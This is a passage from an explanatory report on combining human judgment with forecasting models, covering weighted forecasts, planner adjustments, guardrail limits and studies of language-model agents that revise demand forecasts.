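With home monitoring, the invented hospital needs 50 beds, but the old model still forecasts 60. Staff have noticed that the forecast is too high and subtract eight.

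| Model | Forecast without staff | Forecast after staff subtract eight |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 60 (10 too many) | 52 (2 too many) |
| Retrained after the change | 50 (correct) | 42 (8 too few) |

The staff's corrections look very useful when compared with the fixed model, but their corrected forecast is slightly worse than the retrained model's. If they keep subtracting eight after the retraining, they count the new scheme's effect twice and leave the hospital short of beds. Their correction was still valuable during the days before the retrained model was ready.

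At least one of the field experiments measured what people add to a model that adapts. Revilla and colleagues studied the consumer goods company, which kept training its model during the 50 weeks. People improved the model's longer-range forecasts for established products, but they made its forecasts for new products worse when they intervened at every step.

KLU describes the grocery retailer's AI as self-learning, and Zalando's algorithm recalculates its prices every week from new demand forecasts. George Mason University describes the inputs to the car-parts tool but doesn't say whether anyone retrained it during the experiment.

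None of these studies compared fixed and adapting versions of the same model, each with and without human corrections, before and after a known change. So they can't distinguish corrections that faster retraining would make unnecessary from those that rely on knowledge missing from sales records. The tests of retraining policies described earlier can't either, because no one responded to their alerts.

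The US National Weather Service combines many computer weather forecasts into the National Blend of Models. According to the service's parent agency, NOAA (2026), the system corrects each forecast using recent results and gives more weight to models that have recently done well. *Verification of the National Blend of Models* explains that human forecasters use the blend as guidance for the official forecasts.

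*Developing the National Blend of Models for National Weather Service Operations* (Ruth, Myrick and Peroutka, 2016) found that the automated blend generally outperformed forecasters' official forecasts. But the study scored both against a map of estimated past weather that developers also use to calibrate the blend, which gives the blend an advantage. It also tested an early version of the blend, from ten years ago. Scores averaged across a whole map barely measure performance in rare storms, when a forecaster's correction might matter most.

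## What happens when human knowledge and automated adaptation are combined?

Forecasts that combine human judgment with an algorithm are often more accurate than forecasts from either alone, according to the review *Hybrid Intelligence Forecasting*. The gain depends on which part of the work people do. When home monitoring begins at the invented hospital, the manager knows it will free about ten beds a day, but the model's forecast stays at 60. The hospital could use what the manager knows in several ways.

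| Method | What the manager does | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the output | Changes the forecast from 60 to 50 | Uses the new figure |
| Supply an input | Enters the number of monitors in use | Learns how many beds each monitor frees |
| Weight two forecasts | Makes a separate forecast of 50 | Averages the two, using weights based on past errors |
| Act on selected cases | Sets a limit, or reviews only unusual forecasts | Handles all the other days |

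Editing is the quickest method, but the person has to decide the direction and size of the change, with the mixed results described in the previous section. In the other methods, an algorithm makes part of that decision.

### Learning how much weight a person deserves

Suppose the hospital has recorded how far off the model's and the manager's forecasts were on four ordinary days. Positive numbers mean the forecast was too high.

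| Day | Model's error | Manager's error | Error of weighted forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +6 | +8 | +6.7 |
| 2 | −6 | +8 | −1.0 |
| 3 | +6 | −8 | +1.0 |
| 4 | −6 | −8 | −6.7 |

Let M and H be the average squared errors of the model and the manager, and let C be the average product of their errors. If the manager's forecast gets weight w and the model's gets 1 − w, the average squared error of the combination is

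(1 − w)²M + w²H + 2w(1 − w)C

This is smallest when

w = (M − C)/(M + H − 2C)

M is 36, H is 64 and C is 0, so the manager gets a weight of 0.36 and the model 0.64. The combined forecast has a typical error (the square root of the average squared error) of 4.8 beds, compared with 6 for the model and 8 for the manager. The manager is less accurate than the model but still improves the forecast, because their errors partly cancel on two of the four days.

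Four days are far too few to estimate weights reliably. A hospital with so little data could average the two forecasts instead, which would give a typical error of 5 beds in this example.

The benefit disappears if the manager and the model tend to make the same mistakes, which can easily happen when people see the model's forecast before making their own. If C were 36, the best weight for the manager would be zero. The review lists handling such correlated errors among the field's unsolved problems.

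Weights based on ordinary days also work badly after a change. On the first day of home monitoring, the model forecasts 60 beds and the manager correctly forecasts 50. The weighted forecast is 0.64 × 60 + 0.36 × 50 = 56.4, so it includes only 36% of the manager's 10-bed correction. Weights based on recent errors would shift towards the manager within days, but they would have to shift back once the hospital retrained the model.

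*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* proposes asking people how much to adjust the algorithm's forecast for information it doesn't use, rather than asking them for a complete forecast. The manager would answer "ten fewer", and the forecast would drop from 60 to 50. The paper proves that, because people make random errors, this question leads to more accurate predictions. A complete forecast also contains the manager's errors about ordinary demand, which the model estimates better.

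### Letting an algorithm estimate the size of a change

People are often better at noticing that something will change than at judging how much it will change. *Light-touch forecasting* (2025) examined more than 3.5 million forecasting decisions in two case studies. Planners usually moved forecasts in the right direction and judged the size of cuts well, but judged the size of increases badly.

An adjustment in the right direction still makes a forecast worse if it is more than twice as large as it should be. Suppose a model forecasts sales of 100 units, a planner raises this to 150, and customers buy 120. The planner was right that sales would exceed the forecast, but the error has grown from 20 units to 30. Halving the planner's increase would have reduced the error to 5 units.

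*Light-touch forecasting* proposes a method that relies on what planners do well and otherwise involves them as little as possible. It was about as accurate as more traditional methods. In an online experiment, it reduced the time people spent on planning by 38% compared with ordinary adjustments. The main benefit is therefore less work, although the companies in the case studies might not save the same amount of time.

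Human-Guided Learning, the method that Brau and colleagues developed, needs even less human input. Walton College's *Using Automation as a Tool in Forecasting*, which comes from one of the researchers' universities, explains that a planner only tells the system about a special event, such as a promotion or a holiday, and the algorithm estimates the effect. In a related method, Integrative Judgment Learning, the planner also estimates how strong the effect will be.

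As a simplified example, suppose a shop's planner has flagged three local festivals, and sales on those days were 20, 30 and 25 units above the model's forecasts. When the planner flags a fourth festival, the system adds the average, 25 units, to the forecast. The planner supplies the date, which wasn't available to the model, and the system estimates the size of the effect from past sales. The actual method repeatedly recalculates how much weight to give human judgment and the model's predictions.

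Brau and colleagues compared the methods in a laboratory experiment and a field study, which used more than 3 million data points from a partner company. Human-Guided Learning was more accurate than four established methods:

- people adjusting the model's forecast;
- a statistical correction of people's own forecasts;
- a combination of separate human and model forecasts;
- human judgment as an input to the model.

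It performed about as well as Integrative Judgment Learning, and better under some conditions. Asking planners for the strength of an effect therefore seems to add little, at least when the system has data on similar past events.

The effect of a new kind of event is harder to estimate. On the first day of home monitoring, the hospital has no earlier flagged days for an algorithm to learn from, so the manager has to estimate the effect or wait for outcomes.

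An algorithm can sometimes learn from comparable cases instead. Nair and Huchzermeier (2024), in *Predictably Unpredictable?*, studied Canyon Bicycles, a manufacturer that updates its range every season. The new bicycles have no sales history, and past sales of older ones are a poor guide to demand because popular bicycles often sold out.

A machine learning model that used data on comparable earlier products had 24% less error than the company's experts. When the researchers combined this data with the experts' forecasts, the error fell by a further 14%. If that 14% is measured from the model's error, the combined forecast had about 35% less error than the experts alone. As in the hospital example, the experts were less accurate than the model, but they still knew things about the coming season that weren't in its data.

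Revilla and colleagues, by contrast, found that people more than doubled the error for new products when they intervened at every step. One explanation is that an algorithm at Canyon learned how to use the experts' forecasts, whereas people in the other study could change an algorithm's results. But the companies and products also differed, and neither study compared the two arrangements directly.

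### Choosing where people should act

Revilla and colleagues also drew conclusions about how much people should intervene. Their experiment involved 15 forecasters, each with more than four years' experience. At a medium level of involvement, forecasters reviewed how demand for a product would divide between regions and customers, then adjusted the balance between the company's own forecast and the online retailer's. This second step is a weighted combination in which people set the weights by hand.

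Revilla and colleagues recommend full human involvement for established products over long periods, where uncertainty is low. They recommend full automation for new products over short periods, and medium human involvement in the remaining cases. The evidence for medium involvement is good for established products over two weeks, but weaker for new products over 13 weeks, where its advantage over the model alone was not statistically significant.

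They also suggest relying on automated forecasts during unprecedented events, such as a pandemic, because people's past experience can mislead them. The experiment didn't test this suggestion. Models that rely on past data can also go wrong during such events, as the sepsis alert in Michigan did.

A person can also set a limit and leave everything within it to the algorithm. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (Chen, Hu and Li, 2022) gives the example of a pricing program that recommends $5.10 for a gallon of fuel. The station's manager knows that a nearby competitor charges $4.80, so he or she sets a maximum of $5.00. The station charges $5.00, but it would follow any recommendation below that.

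Chen and colleagues prove that such a limit usually brings no benefit if the algorithm approaches the best decision as its data grows and the person's rule doesn't improve. They find that a limit can help even with plenty of data when the algorithm lacks important knowledge, such as a competitor's price, when it assumes the wrong kind of relation between price and demand, or when its data contains errors.

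Distribution shift can cause similar problems. After home monitoring begins, adding more records from before the change doesn't make the model's forecast more accurate. The manager could limit the forecast to 55 beds, which would reduce the error from ten beds to five. But if influenza then arrived and the model forecast 84 beds, the outdated limit would still hold the forecast at 55, so a limit based on temporary conditions needs an end date.

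### A language model in the planner's role

Language models can also do the planner's work of gathering context and correcting a forecast. In *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this at the Chinese travel company Trip.com. They built an agent, a language model that uses software tools over several steps, and gave it daily ticket sales for one popular domestic air route.

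TimesFM, a forecasting model pretrained on many kinds of data, makes the original forecast. The agent can look up holidays, earlier sales and notes about past errors. It can't change the sales records or the original forecast, only a separate copy. The system permits four operations:

- start the copy from the original forecast;
- multiply, add to or limit the values over a range of dates;
- replace the values on particular dates;
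- apply a list of edits, for periods with several holidays.

The software rejects edits outside the forecast period and can reject repeated or conflicting ones. A log records the dates, reason, evidence and confidence level for each edit, so a planner can see why a forecast changed and, once the sales are known, whether the change helped.

The main test covered 23 days from 1 February 2026, ending with the nine-day Spring Festival holiday. This holiday follows the lunar calendar, so the agent matched it with the 2025 holiday, which began on 28 January. Daily sales during the 2025 holiday ranged from 347 to 523, in units that conceal the company's real figures. The original forecast for the 2026 holiday ranged from 842 to 1,449. The agent replaced it with the 2025 values and made a similar correction for the last days before the holiday.

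The table gives the average error as a percentage of actual sales. Prophet is a standard forecasting program.

| Forecast | During the holiday | All 23 days |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM, without holiday information | 263% | 131% |
| Prophet, with holiday information | 156% | 83% |
| TimesFM, revised by the agent | 33% | 22% |

Percentages exaggerate errors when sales are low. For example, a forecast of 1,200 tickets is 200% too high if actual sales are 400. But the agent's average error measured in tickets was also 80% smaller than Prophet's during the holiday.

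The correction was simple enough that a short program could make it without a language model, by matching the two holidays and copying the previous year's sales. Liao and colleagues didn't compare the agent with such a program. The correction also relied on a single earlier holiday, so it would have failed if 2025 had been an unusual year.

A longer test covered 126 days with four holidays. The agent had the smallest error in all four, but its overall average error was 186 tickets a day, slightly more than Prophet's 183. Based on the published figures, the agent's average error on the 106 days outside the holidays was about 205, compared with 204 for TimesFM and 153 for Prophet. The agent had corrected the forecast for the holidays but left the weaker original forecast in place on ordinary days.

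After each forecast period, the system also compares actual sales with the forecasts and stores the result in the agent's memory. In one week of January 2026, for example, sales averaged 1,327 and the original forecast averaged 1,124, so it recorded that sales were 1.18 times the forecast. The researchers tested this memory on two ordinary weeks. It raised the error from 12% to 13% in the first week and lowered it from 8% to 5% in the second. Two weeks are too few to tell whether the memory helps.

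The agent's instructions also rank its sources of evidence, from the measured results of earlier forecasts down to a user's instructions. A correction based only on what a user says gets a confidence of 0.3, compared with 0.9 when two strong pieces of evidence agree. This gives some protection against hunches. But a manager who reported the start of home monitoring would have no earlier results to support the report, so the agent would treat it as weak evidence.

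The study covers one route and a handful of forecasts, and no human planner took part. An experienced planner would probably also have known that sales on this route fall during Spring Festival. The results show that an agent can add holiday knowledge that a forecasting model lacks, but not whether it does so better than a person. Liao and colleagues call for a larger benchmark and for user approval of revisions that have a large effect.

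### Larger tests of language models

In *JudgeCast*, Kwon, Jeong and Lee (2026) tested a similar system on seven datasets: electricity prices in five markets, electricity demand, and daily retail sales. The language model GPT-5 mini corrects forecasts by Chronos-2, a pretrained forecasting model. GPT-5 mini first rates the expected effect of each outside factor, such as the weather or a promotion, on a five-point scale from strongly downward to strongly upward, then chooses the size of the correction.

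Learning from past corrections is difficult because one error can have several explanations. If a shop sells more than expected during a promotion on a rainy day, the model may have underestimated the promotion or overestimated the effect of the rain. JudgeCast therefore generates four alternative sets of ratings once the outcome is known, and checks whether one of these or the original set leads to the best correction. It stores the best set for later use only if that correction improves on the unrevised forecast. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that the selected explanation may still be wrong.

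JudgeCast had a lower average error than Chronos-2 on all seven datasets. The reductions ranged from 2% to 15% and averaged about 8%, far less than in the Spring Festival test. These figures cover ordinary days as well as special ones, so they are a better guide to everyday use.

It is less clear how much of the gain comes from the language model's judgment, because some of it may come from extra information. In the main comparison, Chronos-2 saw only past values of the series it was forecasting, although it can also use outside factors. However, JudgeCast beat TimeXer, another model designed to use such factors, on every dataset. All the competing methods were automated, so this study has no human comparison either.

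Planners often receive news as text instead of numbers. *Beyond Naïve Prompting* (Ashok, Williams and colleagues, 2025) used 71 forecasting tasks in which a good forecast requires information from a written note. One note explains that past values of zero came from maintenance, so the model should ignore them when estimating the normal level. Asking language models to correct an existing forecast, instead of making one from scratch, improved accuracy by up to 50%.

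The researchers also asked models to explain how the note should affect the forecast before making it. Models often explained the effect correctly but then failed to apply it. Ashok and colleagues call this the "Execution Gap" and found it even in the leading models they tested, including GPT-5.2. Their main criterion was strict, requiring the note to at least halve the error in the affected part of the forecast. Even so, the finding is a reason to check an agent's numbers as well as the reasons in its log.

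These tasks may also be easier than a planner's work in one respect, because every note is relevant. Planners receive a lot of information they should ignore, and the promotion experiments in the previous section showed that such details can distract people.

A more cautious use of language models is to pick out the forecasts that a person should review. *The Forecast Critic* (2025) tested whether models could do this when a promotion was coming. A forecast that showed no rise in sales was unreasonable if past promotions had raised sales, but fine if they had made no difference. Newer versions of Claude did worse than older ones. The paper calls this especially concerning because a missed promotion is one of the main errors such a system should catch.
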